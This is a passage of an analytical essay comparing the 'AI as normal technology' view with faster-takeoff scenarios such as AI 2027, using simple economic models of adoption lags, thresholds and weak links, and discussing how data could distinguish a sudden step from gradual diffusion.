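Narayanan and Kapoor accept that software has removed one old source of delay. People who took up the internet in the 1990s often waited years for computers to become affordable, and practised at work or at a friend's house in the meantime, so they knew roughly what to do with a home connection when they got one. With AI, a new ability reaches everyone at once, and people have to decide straight away whether to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor at first dismissed the feeling that AI was arriving like a tsunami as a cognitive bias, but in the guide they changed their minds and gave instant deployment as a real cause of that feeling. They allow that it "probably made diffusion slightly faster", but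 offer no estimate to support "slightly".

Narayanan and Kapoor make a larger concession about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then repeat the process. They doubt that this would overcome obstacles outside the laboratory. But they wrote in *AGI is not a milestone* that it might bring "some discontinuities in impact", even if widespread diffusion was slower. In a footnote to the guide, they wrote that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if it happened. In a keynote to machine-learning researchers, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework as correct "unless and until" such a break occurs.

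Kapoor and colleagues report that expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents produced in an open-ended test, and they conclude that agents can't yet do such research alone. The test doesn't measure how much agents speed up human researchers, which could matter well before agents can do the research alone.

Kapoor and Narayanan also limit the argument to productive uses. In May 2026, they noted in their newsletter, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, that attackers can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt a technology. A criminal can use a new hacking tool without a training budget or approval from a legal department. The damage from a released ability could therefore come suddenly, while its benefits spread over years.

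### Cautious and aggressive adopters

Scott Alexander, a doctor and blogger, co-wrote *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI automates AI research and quickly becomes far more capable than people. He and his colleagues replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, arguing that the most aggressive users determine the speed of adoption and that Narayanan and Kapoor had looked at the most cautious.

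A hospital that wants a sepsis tool holds meetings, pays millions, hires specialists to install it and trains its doctors, whereas a doctor can get a second opinion from ChatGPT by typing in the treatment plan. Alexander's team cited a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which adoption among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Much of this use had bypassed the institutions that were supposed to slow it down. The team was also more concerned with AI laboratories, governments and armed forces than with the average firm. The laboratories are lightly regulated and very good at using AI, so few of the usual obstacles apply to them.

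Narayanan and Kapoor declined to answer Alexander point by point because they felt he had mostly talked past them, but they did address the kind of statistic he used. They noted that an American Medical Association survey found that most doctors used AI, but it counted transcribing dictated notes as use. About 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for help with a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The gap between 12% and 76% suggests that the reported rate depends heavily on how a survey defines use and whom it asks, and neither number measures whether patients were treated faster or better.

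Alexander argues persuasively that AI use can begin quickly. But a few aggressive users can't change a whole industry's output unless they grow at the expense of the others. In *Lab vs. Life*, a mostly sympathetic analysis of Alexander's essay, the technology writer Steve Newman described how this could happen. Start-ups, lightly regulated countries or companies that ignore the rules, as Uber ignored taxi laws, might adopt AI early and then outcompete everyone else. Newman added that AI might adapt to existing jobs, so firms would not have to redesign the jobs around it.

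The Knight First Amendment Institute essay gives a partial answer, using the example of self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and became the leader, while Cruise was more aggressive and lost its licence, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which was notorious for lax safety. Narayanan and Kapoor expect markets and regulators to punish carelessness in other fields too. That seems right for medicine and transport. Mistakes in advertising or routine software do much less harm, so Newman's early adopters would have a better chance there.

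Newman thinks the view reduces to a prediction that there is no fast path to AI so general that it no longer follows the pattern of earlier technologies, and a choice by people to keep supervising AI even when it is tempting to stop. He observes that this temptation will grow as AI improves.

### Whether any evidence could refute the view

Critics also complain that no speed of diffusion could prove Narayanan and Kapoor wrong. The two have invited this complaint by describing their thesis as "almost tautological" to many readers, telling people not to change their minds over a breakthrough, and declining to say what the world will look like in 2035. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* objects that Narayanan applies the word "normal" even to a future in which chief executives could leave most of their big decisions to AI. *AI is Not Normal Technology* says that an argument from continuity,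 pushed to its limit, implies that no change can ever be greater than the ones before it.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that they are offering a causal framework and a recommendation as well as a forecast, and that the framework seems empty only to people who already accept it. People who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle do not accept it. This is a fair defence of the framework, but it confirms that the framework alone predicts very little. The forecast of "decades, not years" is easier to test, because it would be false if most industries reorganised around AI within five years and output rose to match.

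In November 2025 they and three of the *AI 2027* authors agreed on a further test of the normal-technology view in a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk. The statement defines "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate at least as well as the best people, and do virtually everything they do faster and more cheaply. The signatories agree that if anyone develops and deploys such a system within a decade, the normal-technology view "has failed and/or is no longer useful". At the time, the *AI 2027* authors' median dates for strong AGI ran from 2030 to 2035.

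The two camps also agreed that until strong AGI arrives, AI will be a normal technology and will diffuse fairly gradually. The *AI 2027* camp added that the change might begin somewhat earlier. So even people who expect AI to transform the world within ten years did not expect ordinary products to cause a sudden jump in the economy. But both camps were too cautious about capabilities. They expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, but by mid-2026 an OpenAI model had disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry. That doesn't show that diffusion is fast, but it makes an early test of the gradual view more likely.

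The agreed test would still miss a case in which weaker AI spread through the economy within a few years. Alexander has since proposed a measure that would catch it, the "diffusion gap", which *My AI Opinions* defines as the time between the arrival of AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and the date when AI does half of them. A gap of two years would be very hard to reconcile with Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast, and a gap of twenty would support it. The two sides would probably disagree about when the gap began, because Narayanan and Kapoor deny that laboratory tests can show whether an AI could do a job. They promised a full analysis of diffusion speed in 2025, and the subject is now on the agenda of STABL, the non-profit research organisation that Kapoor and colleagues announced in November 2026.

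## How a sudden release can turn into a gradual effect

A product can reach everyone on the same day and still change output slowly, while a technology that improves steadily can spread suddenly. Three simple models from economics and sociology show when each happens. In the first, people adopt after different delays. In the second, people wait until a tool is good enough for them. In the third, one slow stage of production holds back the rest. Numbers without a named source are illustrations, not estimates.

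### Adopters with different delays

Suppose that a release would raise output by an amount J once everyone had put it to productive use. Let F(s) be the share of eventual adopters whose adoption lag has ended s months after the release. The total impact at time t is then a sum over every release so far:

Impact(t) = sum of J × F(t − release date)

The simplest assumption about F is that everyone who hasn't yet adopted has the same chance of adopting each month. They may be procrastinating, or waiting for an old machine to wear out. Young (2006) calls this inertia in *Innovation Diffusion in Heterogeneous Populations*. If the average lag is τ months, F(s) = 1 − e^(−s/τ), where e is about 2.718. With an average lag of 12 months, 8% of adopters are using the product productively after one month, 63% after a year and 86% after two years.

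A step in ability produces a kink in impact. Output does not jump on the day of the release, but starts rising at J/τ a month, and the rise slows as fewer people are left to adopt the new ability.

Suppose that companies have long made equally important releases every T months. Growth is proportional to the number of people still waiting to adopt past releases, so it falls by a factor of e^(T/τ) between one release and the next, and the next release brings it back up. In the table, a release comes every 12 months and eventually adds 12 units of output, so average growth is 1 unit a month in every row.

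| Average lag | Monthly growth just after a release | Monthly growth just before the next | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4.07 | 0.07 | 55 |
| 12 months | 1.58 | 0.58 | 2.7 |
| 60 months | 1.10 | 0.90 | 1.2 |

With a three-month lag, output surges each year and then almost stops growing. If the lag is five years, growth stays within about 10% of its average, and ordinary noise would hide the release dates completely.

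The same arithmetic shows that the gap between what products make possible and what people get from them averages 3 units in the first row and 60 in the last. The economy with the largest gap therefore has the smoothest growth. A wide gap between ability and use may only mean that lags are long, although OpenAI and others cite it as a sign of gains to come.

Some people adopt much faster than others. Young proves that under inertia any mixture of fast and slow adopters gives a curve that rises steeply and then flattens, because the eager people adopt first and the reluctant ones remain. Claude Code's first users at Anthropic fit this pattern. If all the engineers had been equally likely to start each day, the share who had used it would have risen from 50% by the fifth day to about 98% within a month, but ten months later it was only somewhat above 80%.

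An average lag can hide a mix of fast and slow adopters. If half the adopters have an average lag of 3 months and the other half 60, the overall average is 31.5 months. If everyone had that average lag, the ratio with yearly releases would be only 1.5, but in the mixed population it is 5.3. The faster half produces a visible kink at every release, while most of the slower half's gains are still years away. Someone who expects jumps and someone who expects decades of diffusion could both find support in the same data.

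Even a kink appears only if some people finish adopting almost at once. Suppose users must learn the product and then reorganise their work, and each stage takes six months on average. The average lag is still 12 months, and 59% of users finish both stages within a year, close to the 63% in the one-stage case. But only 1.2% finish in the first month, compared with 8% with one stage. The growth caused by the release starts at zero and peaks six months later, so a researcher looking for a break at the release date would find none.

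Historical adoption lags have mostly been long. *Technology diffusion* (Stokey, 2021) reviews the economist Edwin Mansfield's classic study of twelve innovations in coal, steel, brewing and the railways. Half of the larger firms in the relevant industry had adopted each innovation within 0.9 to 15 years, with an average of 7.8. If these lags had followed the formula above, the average lag would have been about 16 months for the fastest innovation and about 11 years for the typical one. Yearly releases would then have given ratios of 2.2 and 1.1.

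The comparison is rough. All but one of the twelve innovations required firms to buy heavy equipment, so they should adopt software faster. On the other hand, Mansfield counted a firm as soon as it adopted an innovation, even if the firm had not yet learned to use it well.

### People who wait until a tool is good enough

People may also have good reasons to wait. In a threshold model, as in Mollick's example of digital cameras, each person adopts a technology once its benefit to them exceeds its cost. The share of people who have adopted it is the share whose threshold it has already passed.

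Suppose a tool's quality starts at zero and rises by one point a month, and each potential user adopts it once it reaches their threshold. The thresholds follow a bell curve centred on 50 points. If their standard deviation is 20 points, 8% of users adopt between months 48 and 52, and adoption takes 51 months to climb from 10% to 90%. If the standard deviation is 1 point, 95% adopt in those four months. The tool improves at the same pace in both cases, and no ability is held back for a later release. A rush of new users is therefore weak evidence that a product overhang existed.

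Thresholds can also move. Stokey reports that the economists Rodolfo Manuelli and Ananth Seshadri explain the slow spread of the tractor, Cherny's comparison for AI, in this way. Tractor prices fell most sharply before 1920, when few farmers were buying. Farmers adopted tractors quickly from the mid-1930s to the end of the Second World War, when rising wages made saving labour more valuable. A staff shortage could likewise push many firms into using AI even if the model and the product stayed the same.

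A product can move the threshold too. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) assumes that a firm gives a task to AI when computing and human review together cost no more than doing the task by hand. Suppose a task takes an hour and the wage is $50 an hour. If reviewing and correcting the AI's work takes 54 minutes, the firm saves $5 in labor and will use AI only if computing costs no more than that. A product that makes the work easier to check, and cuts review to 36 minutes, raises the limit to $20 even if the model doesn't improve. The number of tasks that switch depends on how many have computing costs between $5 and $20. If the firm must also pay to integrate the product, the savings have to cover that as well.

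Some people act only after enough others have. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, imagined 100 people in a square. One will riot unprompted, another will join after seeing one rioter, another after seeing two, and so on up to 99. Everyone ends up rioting. But if the person who needed to see one rioter now needs to see two, only the first person riots, although the two crowds are almost identical. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behaviour makes such outcomes less fragile, presumably because somebody joins early and restarts the chain.

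A large cascade isn't necessarily fast. In Granovetter's first crowd, only one person joins in each round, so the number of rioters rises in a straight line. The cascade would be faster if people's thresholds were clustered. If ten people needed no example and the other 90 each needed to see ten others rioting, the whole crowd would be rioting by the second round. Such cascades should matter more for an agent that has to arrange meetings with other people's agents than for a chatbot, which is useful even to someone whose friends have never heard of it.

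*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on whether AI becomes useful for many tasks at once. The researchers collected more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of AI's work on over 6,000 text-based tasks. They found little sign of "crashing waves", in which ability jumps abruptly on a narrow set of tasks. Success on tasks that take a person about an hour and a half rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

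This is evidence that ability rose steadily, at least until autumn 2025 and for work in text. Adoption could still be sudden if many users have similar standards. If most firms refused to use a tool that succeeded less than 90% of the time, a slow climb from 89% to 91% would lead them all to adopt it at about the same time.

### Why a rush of adoption may barely move output

Someone who switches to AI on the day it becomes cheaper than human labor gains almost nothing that day, because the two still cost nearly the same. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) derives this result for automation in general. In its model, firms automate a task when machines and people cost the same, so the switch itself adds no productivity. The gain comes later, because machines improve faster than people do.

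A product overhang can cause a step in both adoption and output, whereas clustered thresholds alone cause a step in adoption but only a kink in output. Suppose a task costs $50 by hand, and the cost of doing it with AI falls from $50 to $20 over a year in which no product lets anyone use the AI. When the product appears, a firm that adopts it immediately saves $30 on every task. Had the product existed all along, the firm would have switched when doing the task with AI cost $50, and its saving per task would have grown gradually from zero to $30 over the year. For firms that have to pay to switch, the effect falls somewhere between the two, since they wait until the savings are large enough to cover the cost of switching.

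In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) find a similar pattern inside a single workflow. In their model, AI can carry out several consecutive steps as a chain, and a person checks only the final result. If the result is wrong, the AI tries the whole chain again. In one example, a worker does two steps by hand until the quality of AI, on a scale from 0 to 1, reaches 0.5. The firm then gives the easier step to AI, and at about 0.92 it chains both.

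At that second threshold, the division of labour between person and machine changes abruptly, but the work takes about 10.3 minutes both just before and just after, so the switch itself saves no time. Productivity then rises faster as AI improves, because each small improvement saves almost 30 times as much time as it did just before the switch. With perfect AI, the job would take 4 minutes.

Another example from Demirer and colleagues shows how much time a new product could save without a better model. A job has three steps, and AI is much worse than the worker at the middle one. If a person must check every AI step separately, the best arrangement leaves two steps to the worker and takes 35.4 minutes. If AI can run all three steps before anyone checks, the job takes 15.6 minutes. Demirer and colleagues let firms choose either arrangement from the start. But if the only product for sale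 were a chat window that forced people to check each step, an agent that could run the whole chain would cut the time by 56% with the same model. The chain succeeds only about a quarter of the time, so this result assumes that people can recognise a failure and that a retry requires nothing except another check.

The order of the steps also matters. When Demirer and colleagues place two steps that AI does fairly well next to each other, the firm has AI do both as a chain, but when they put a difficult step in between, the firm uses no AI at all. Two companies with the same tasks in different orders can therefore reach their thresholds for using AI years apart, which is one reason to expect adoption to be spread out over time.

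### Weak links

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer described production in which one failed component can ruin everything else. He called this the O-ring theory, after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Suppose a report is usable only if both its research and its writing are sound, and each is independently sound half the time. A quarter of the reports are then usable. Perfecting the research raises the share to half. Perfecting the writing as well raises it to 100%, so the second improvement adds twice as much as the first.

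In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) apply Kremer's idea to firms that choose which tasks to automate. Automating one task changes the return to automating the others, so a firm may have to adopt several tools together, even when the quality of each has improved smoothly. Gans calls such adoption "lumpy" in *The Last Ten Per Cent*.

Economists usually describe weaker forms of this dependence with an elasticity of substitution, which says how easily one input can replace another. The following formula has an elasticity of 0.25:

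Y = [0.5X^(−3) + 0.5H^(−3)]^(−1/3)

Y is output. X is the input AI produces, such as code, and H is the input people supply, such as code review and decisions about what to build. X and H both start at 1.

| X | H | Output Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.21 |
| 8 | 1 | 1.26 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 1.26 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.51 |

Raising X eightfold lifts output by only 26%, and nearly all of that comes from the first doubling. Once X is plentiful, its term in the formula is close to zero and H limits output. Doubling H then almost doubles output. If H had doubled first, output would have risen by 21%, and the eightfold rise in X would then have more than doubled it. So whichever improvement comes last appears to cause most of the gain.

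The pattern is sharper with more stages. If there are ten equally important stages with the same elasticity, and each release doubles the capacity of a different stage, the first release raises output by 3%, the fifth by 5% and the tenth by 19%. Weak links therefore reduce the effect of early releases and increase the effect of the one that removes the last constraint. An AI product could have a large effect even after a long run of disappointing ones, but the disappointing results are no reason to think that the next product will remove the last constraint.

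The same improvement also has a greater effect when it enters closer to the finished product, as Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) show in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*. With the formula above and their elasticity of 0.25, estimated from software data, doubling the input to the final stage raises output by 21%. Doubling the input one stage earlier raises output by only 9%.

All these figures hold human work fixed, which is unrealistic in the long run. Gans and Goldfarb point out that automating some tasks leaves workers more time for the rest, which they then do better. In the formula, suppose half the staff made X and half supplied H. If AI takes over X and everyone moves to H, output reaches 2.51, compared with 1.26 if nobody moves. Output rises by the first 26% as soon as people use the AI, but the larger gain comes only as staff retrain and move. That could be quick for programmers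 who switch to reviewing code, but they can't simply switch to approving drugs.

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Stanford economist Charles Jones draws the same conclusion for whole economies. He argues that growth will speed up a great deal only after the vast majority of weak links have been automated, even though he readily accepts that AI's capabilities will keep growing very rapidly, as Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) explains.

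Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, but had kept improving the machines they already used, 87% of the productivity growth up to 2023 would have been lost. When machines improve only at a fixed set of tasks, the tasks that people still do soon become weak links that limit output. In their simulation of the future, annual growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, growth explodes in about 2060, but only when the last weak links disappear.

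These results are preliminary, and they assume an elasticity well below 1. Jones and Tonetti also used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to work out which tasks businesses had automated in each year, a step they call "heroic". The exact dates deserve little confidence, but the slow acceleration before any explosion follows from the assumption that every task is essential.

### When a whole country could see a step

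National output rises in a sudden step only if many industries gain within the same short period. Suppose a product raises output by 20% in an industry that makes up 5% of the economy. National output eventually rises by 1%, but if the gains take a year to arrive on average, it rises by only about 0.2% in the first three months, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations. If 20 industries of this size gained at the same moment, national output would jump by 20%. If they gained one after another at six-month intervals, the increase would be spread over ten years at about 2% a year, which is very large but gradual.

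Hybrid corn spread region by region. Breeders knew how to produce it, but they had to develop a separate variety for each region, and farmers couldn't switch until a seed company sold one suited to their area. According to Stokey's account of research by the economist Zvi Griliches, hybrids reached 10% of the corn acreage in parts of Iowa in 1935, but not until 1949 in parts of Alabama. Each region had something like its own product overhang, and seed companies ended these overhangs at different times over about 14 years. Telephone companies likewise automated their exchanges one at a time.

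Unlike corn seed, a new AI model becomes available to product developers in every industry on the same day, so many products could improve together. Whether they do depends on how much separate work each field still needs.

Companies may also choose to release their inventions at the same time. *Implementation Cycles* (Shleifer, 1986) describes a model economy in which firms make inventions at different times but hold them back until demand is high. Demand is high when many firms introduce their inventions at once, so they all wait for the same moment. In theory, this could create a deliberate overhang across the economy, but AI companies that expect a rival to overtake them within months have little reason to wait.

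Weak links can produce a large late gain even when releases are staggered. If industries depend on one another as the ten stages did, the last release adds 19% to output, although the other nine came years earlier. But users still take time to adopt it. In the first month, output would rise by 5.5% if the average adoption lag were 3 months, by 1.5% if it were 12 months and by 0.3% if it were 60 months.

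The dispute between the two camps is therefore about how long the lags are, whether they end at the same time in different industries, and whether a product relieves the constraint holding back output. Aschenbrenner's drop-in worker would need almost no time to integrate, could start in many industries at once, and would supply the human input H as well as X, so the formulas give a jump. Narayanan and Kapoor expect long lags that begin at different dates, and they expect people to keep supplying H, so the same formulas give a slow rise. Quick adoption alone isn't enough to produce a jump, because even a product that everyone uses within a week will hardly raise output if it only adds to an input already in plentiful supply.

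## What each view predicts for the data

People on both sides expect users to try a new product quickly, so even a record number of sign-ups would not settle the dispute. Their forecasts differ on finished work, employment and productivity. In the table, S marks an expected shape that a writer on that side has stated, and I marks one inferred from that side's arguments. Neither side gives deadlines for particular data series, so the times are also inferred, except for "decades", which is Narayanan and Kapoor's own word.

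| Series | If a product releases stored ability | If adoption and institutions set the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-ups | Step within weeks (I) | Step within weeks, then much slower growth (S) |
| Intensity of use, such as hours per worker | Step within three months (I) | Smooth rise over years (S) |
| AI company revenue | Lag, then an abrupt rise within six months of the right product (S) | Growth over years, possibly fast, with no break at the release (I) |
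| Intermediate output, such as code written | Step within three months (I) | Step within a year in fields that get a good product (I) |
| Finished output | Step within two or three quarters (I) | Little change at first, then a rise over years (S) |
| Employment in exposed jobs | Step, probably downwards, within a year (I) | Gradual change over years, with sudden losses in a few occupations (S) |
| Sector productivity | Steps in many sectors within the same year (I) | Rises over years, starting at different dates in different sectors (I) |
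| National productivity | Step within about a year (I) | Smooth rise over decades (S) |

The jump column has few S marks because the writers who expect jumps seldom say which statistic will jump. Aschenbrenner uses "somewhat discontinuous" to describe economic value in general, and he names a specific statistic only in his footnote about revenue.

### Where the forecasts part

Both sides can accept a sudden jump in the amount of code written, because speeding up one stage of the work doesn't speed up the others. According to the joint statement in Asterisk, the same applies to AI research. When AI automates part of the process, something else becomes the bottleneck, and total progress speeds up, "but not dramatically so". Narayanan and Kapoor add in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that AI tends to help with the parts of a job that earlier software had already made fast,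 while regulation and other outside constraints hold up the rest.

The two columns disagree from the finished output row downwards. The best evidence for jumps would be finished output, employment and productivity all moving in many sectors within a few quarters of one release. A step in a single sector would be much weaker evidence, because Narayanan and Kapoor expect sectors to change at different times.

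The same is true of a single occupation. In his slides on the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan compares AI with the internet, which over a few decades eliminated some professions but gave most workers a new tool. He also notes that in 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, wanted hospitals to stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Forecasters now expect radiology to grow for decades. In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan repeated that rapid and widespread job losses were unlikely. Only simultaneous collapses in several unrelated occupations would count against their claim.

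Revenue is harder to interpret. The AI Futures Project suggests that what people will pay may be the simplest measure of how much AI matters to them, but most revenue forecasts give an amount and a date without describing the growth in between. FutureSearch's *Where the AI 2027 Report Gets It Wrong on Superintelligence Timelines* (2025) describes how a leading laboratory could plausibly reach $100 billion in revenue by mid-2027. Reaching that figure would not favour either view, because a company could do so through steady exponential growth or a sudden jump. Hours of use are also ambiguous. Alexander and his colleagues expect them to rise quickly, but point out that Amazon has changed shopping even though the average person spends only a few minutes a week on it.

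Each side also has a way to explain away a bad result. If the data show no jump, a believer in overhangs can say that the right product has not arrived. Ajeya Cotra, who studies how to anticipate very advanced AI, described a scenario that makes this explanation more plausible. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Narayanan published in April 2025, she worried that companies will use AI almost entirely to build better AI, so that most of its effects come late and people outside feel them suddenly. Until then, data from outside the companies would look just as the gradual view predicts. Narayanan replied that the effect on the rest of the world would be gradual "no matter what happens inside AI companies".

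Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, doubt that evidence will gradually settle the question. Fast uptake with little change in national output could mean that integration is slow, or it could be the early part of a "productivity J-curve", in which firms spend years on training and reorganisation before the gains show up in the statistics. This ambiguity is a good reason to test specific claims rather than the two views in general. For example, the claim that a named product will raise finished output in a named industry by at least 10% within three quarters can be shown false at the end of that period, whatever happens later.

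### How to test for a step

An event study compares outcomes before and after a dated event, usually against a similar group that the event did not affect. Researchers should choose the date, the data series, the time limit and the smallest change that counts before they look at the results. If they instead search 20 quarters for a break, using a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time, they have a 64% chance of finding at least one even if nothing happened, assuming the false alarms are independent. Researchers should also choose the date carefully, because a few users often get a product early, as Anthropic's staff did with Claude Code.

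The comparison group removes changes that would have happened anyway. If output per worker rises by 8% in jobs that can use a new product and by 5% in similar jobs that can't, the estimated effect is 3 percentage points. But it is hard to find workers who aren't affected by a release of general-purpose AI. If people in the comparison group also use the product, the estimate will usually be too low. A staggered launch helps, because customers who get the product six months later can serve as the comparison until then.

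To separate a step from a kink, researchers can fit this formula to the series:

Y = a + b × t + c × D + d × D × t

Y is the outcome, and t is the time since the event and is negative before it. D is 0 up to the event and 1 afterwards. The usual slope is b, the step is c, and the change in slope is d.

In the invented kink series, application releases grew by 2 points a week up to week 4 and by 11 points a week after that. They averaged 103 in the first four weeks and 133.5 in the last four, so a simple before-and-after comparison would show a gain of about 30 points, which could be mistaken for a step. With the event at week 4, the formula gives c = 0 and d = 9, which means a kink and no step. For the step series, it gives a c of about 50 and a d close to zero. Under the adoption-lag formula, a new product whose users adopt it after different delays should produce something like the kink.

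Placebo dates are dates on which nobody released anything relevant. If the same test finds an equally large jump on 8 of 40 placebo dates, ordinary fluctuations produce such a jump about one time in five, and the jump on the real date is weak evidence that the release had an effect. Researchers can also run the test on work that the product could not have affected. Even a step that passes all these checks could come from a better model released on the same day.

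### Why a few quarters are not enough

Suppose a product eventually raises an industry's output by 2 points on an index that starts at 100. Ordinary fluctuations move quarterly output around its trend with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. If the effect is a jump, output is 2 points above trend from the first quarter onwards. If it is a two-year rise, output gains 0.25 points each quarter and reaches 2 points above trend in the eighth. A first-quarter reading of 1 point above trend could therefore be a jump partly hidden by a downward fluctuation, or the start of a slow rise exaggerated by an upward one.

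The table gives the chance of mistaking a real jump for a gradual rise. In the middle column, the analyst knows the final gain will be 2 points and only has to decide which of the two paths the data follow. In the last column, the analyst doesn't know the final gain, so they check whether a flat line or a steady climb from zero fits the figures better.

| Quarters of data | Chance of error if the final gain is known | Chance of error if it is unknown |
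|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 50% |
| 2 | 7% | 29% |
| 3 | 5% | 20% |
| 4 | 4% | 15% |
| 8 | 3% | 5% |

The last column is the realistic case, because nobody knows the final gain in advance. With one quarter of data, the analyst does no better than a coin toss, since a single point can't show whether a series is flat or climbing. With a year of data, the analyst would still miss a real jump about one time in seven.

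Even these figures are optimistic, because they hold only if the analyst knows the earlier trend exactly and each quarter's fluctuation is independent of the last. In practice, a recession lasts several quarters and can look like a step, and statistical agencies revise their first estimates.

Big jumps are much easier to detect. If output rose by 10 points in one quarter, with the same fluctuations, the chance of error would be below 1% by the second quarter. Data can therefore rule out the economy-wide surge that Aschenbrenner describes long before they can rule out a modest jump.

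More frequent data, or data from many industries, can shorten the wait if the extra observations aren't too noisy. Sarma and colleagues argue that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative abilities arrive in the late 2020s. They recommend tracking many indicators in real time, with systems that can detect discontinuities as well as extend trends. This approach is closer to quantitative finance than to ordinary technology forecasting.

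### Exponential growth on a linear chart

On a linear chart, steady exponential growth seems to take off at a date that depends on when the chart ends. If a company's revenue doubles every six months, the line stays below a tenth of its final height until about 20 months before the end, then rises steeply. A chart ending in December 2024 therefore seems to show a take-off in spring 2023. If the same growth continues, a chart ending in December 2026 seems to show the take-off in spring 2025, and the growth in 2023 looks flat. People are likely to credit the apparent take-off to any product launched around that time.

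A logarithmic chart doesn't have this false bend, so a step shows up as a sudden shift to a higher line and a kink as a change in steepness. But small steps are hard to see on a chart that covers a wide range. If a series grows a thousandfold, a 20% jump takes up less than 3% of the chart's height. It is safest to apply the step formula to the logarithm of the series, so that c measures a percentage jump and d a change in the growth rate.

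The forecasters who expect the fastest progress don't predict a discontinuity. "There are no discontinuities in our model", Alexander's team wrote for the AI Futures Project. They compared an exponential curve to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but still dangerous to ski down. Perfectly smooth growth in revenue or ability on a logarithmic chart would count against a step at a particular product launch, but not against *AI 2027*.

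### Indicators that the two camps have proposed

Some members of the *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* camps have tried to agree on measurements, with limited success. According to their joint statement in Asterisk, participants at a two-day workshop in July 2025 looked for strongly held disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Both camps thought AI might match or beat experts on all the main benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, so high scores wouldn't favor either view. They said they were continuing to work together on metrics that could distinguish the two.

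In their September 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor planned to turn the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a standard system for testing AI agents, into an early-warning system that would identify when agents had crossed the ability thresholds needed for transformative effects in particular fields. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* describes 21,730 test runs on nine models and reports that the system cuts an evaluation from weeks to hours.

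They called these thresholds "necessary but not always sufficient" for impact, and accepted that crossing them would put their argument under much more strain. Both sides could use the date a threshold was crossed to measure how long the impact took. A rise in the field's finished output within months would mean the obstacles outside the technology were weak, while a rise that took ten years would mean they were strong. The date could also help establish when Alexander's proposed "diffusion gap" began.

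In April 2026 they launched CRUX, a related project that uses a different method. Its 17 researchers include Toner and Newman and have a range of expectations about AI. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues explain in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* that developers can train a model to do well at anything precise enough to be a benchmark. CRUX therefore gives agents a few long, untidy tasks in the real world. In its first test, an agent built a simple iPhone app and got it into Apple's App Store. It made two errors, one of which a person had to fix. The run cost about $1,000, but building and submitting the app took only $25, and most of the rest went on checking the app's status.

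The team told Apple about the result a month before publishing it and warned that app stores might soon receive thousands of automated submissions. Anyone with the store's records could check this prediction by counting submissions. But submissions are an intermediate output, and a large increase in new apps would not show that people found them useful.

Other lists and scorecards mostly track AI capabilities and revenue. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress on quantitative measures was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. One of the graders later wrote in a comment on Second Thoughts, Newman's newsletter, that revenue was ahead of the scenario. The independent *AI 2027 Tracker* gives each prediction a status and lists what would change it. These checks are useful, but a forecaster could be right about every benchmark and revenue figure and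 still be wrong about national productivity.

Newman's own indicators in *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, from early 2025, are closer to measures of actual use. If AI were on a fast path, he expected that by 2026 people would be giving it longer and longer tasks and adoption would have spread beyond enthusiasts. But he warned that inertia and regulation could delay adoption outside the AI laboratories without slowing the laboratories themselves, so weak adoption would not rule out a fast path.

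In 2018, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed measuring the speed of AI takeoff by the output of the whole economy. As Sarma and colleagues describe it, a takeoff is slow if output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years means growing about 19% a year, so even this "slow" takeoff is far faster than anything Narayanan and Kapoor expect. The measure is clear but would give a very late warning.

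Narayanan prefers to assess each worldview using a set of indicators and some human judgement, because a claim such as "the outside world limits the speed of AI" is too broad for a yes-or-no forecast. He did tell Cotra what might change his mind. He would find it very convincing if a small team built an agent reliable enough to shop or plan a wedding, even at an impractical cost. She also asked about a general-purpose assistant, available in 2025 or 2026, that could send emails and book flights and worked well enough that he would want to use it. He said this would be a "big shift", because it would mean that developers had overcome half a dozen separate barriers within a year or two. People would have to find the assistant reliable enough to keep using, so a launch alone wouldn't meet that condition.

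## Product launches built on models that already existed

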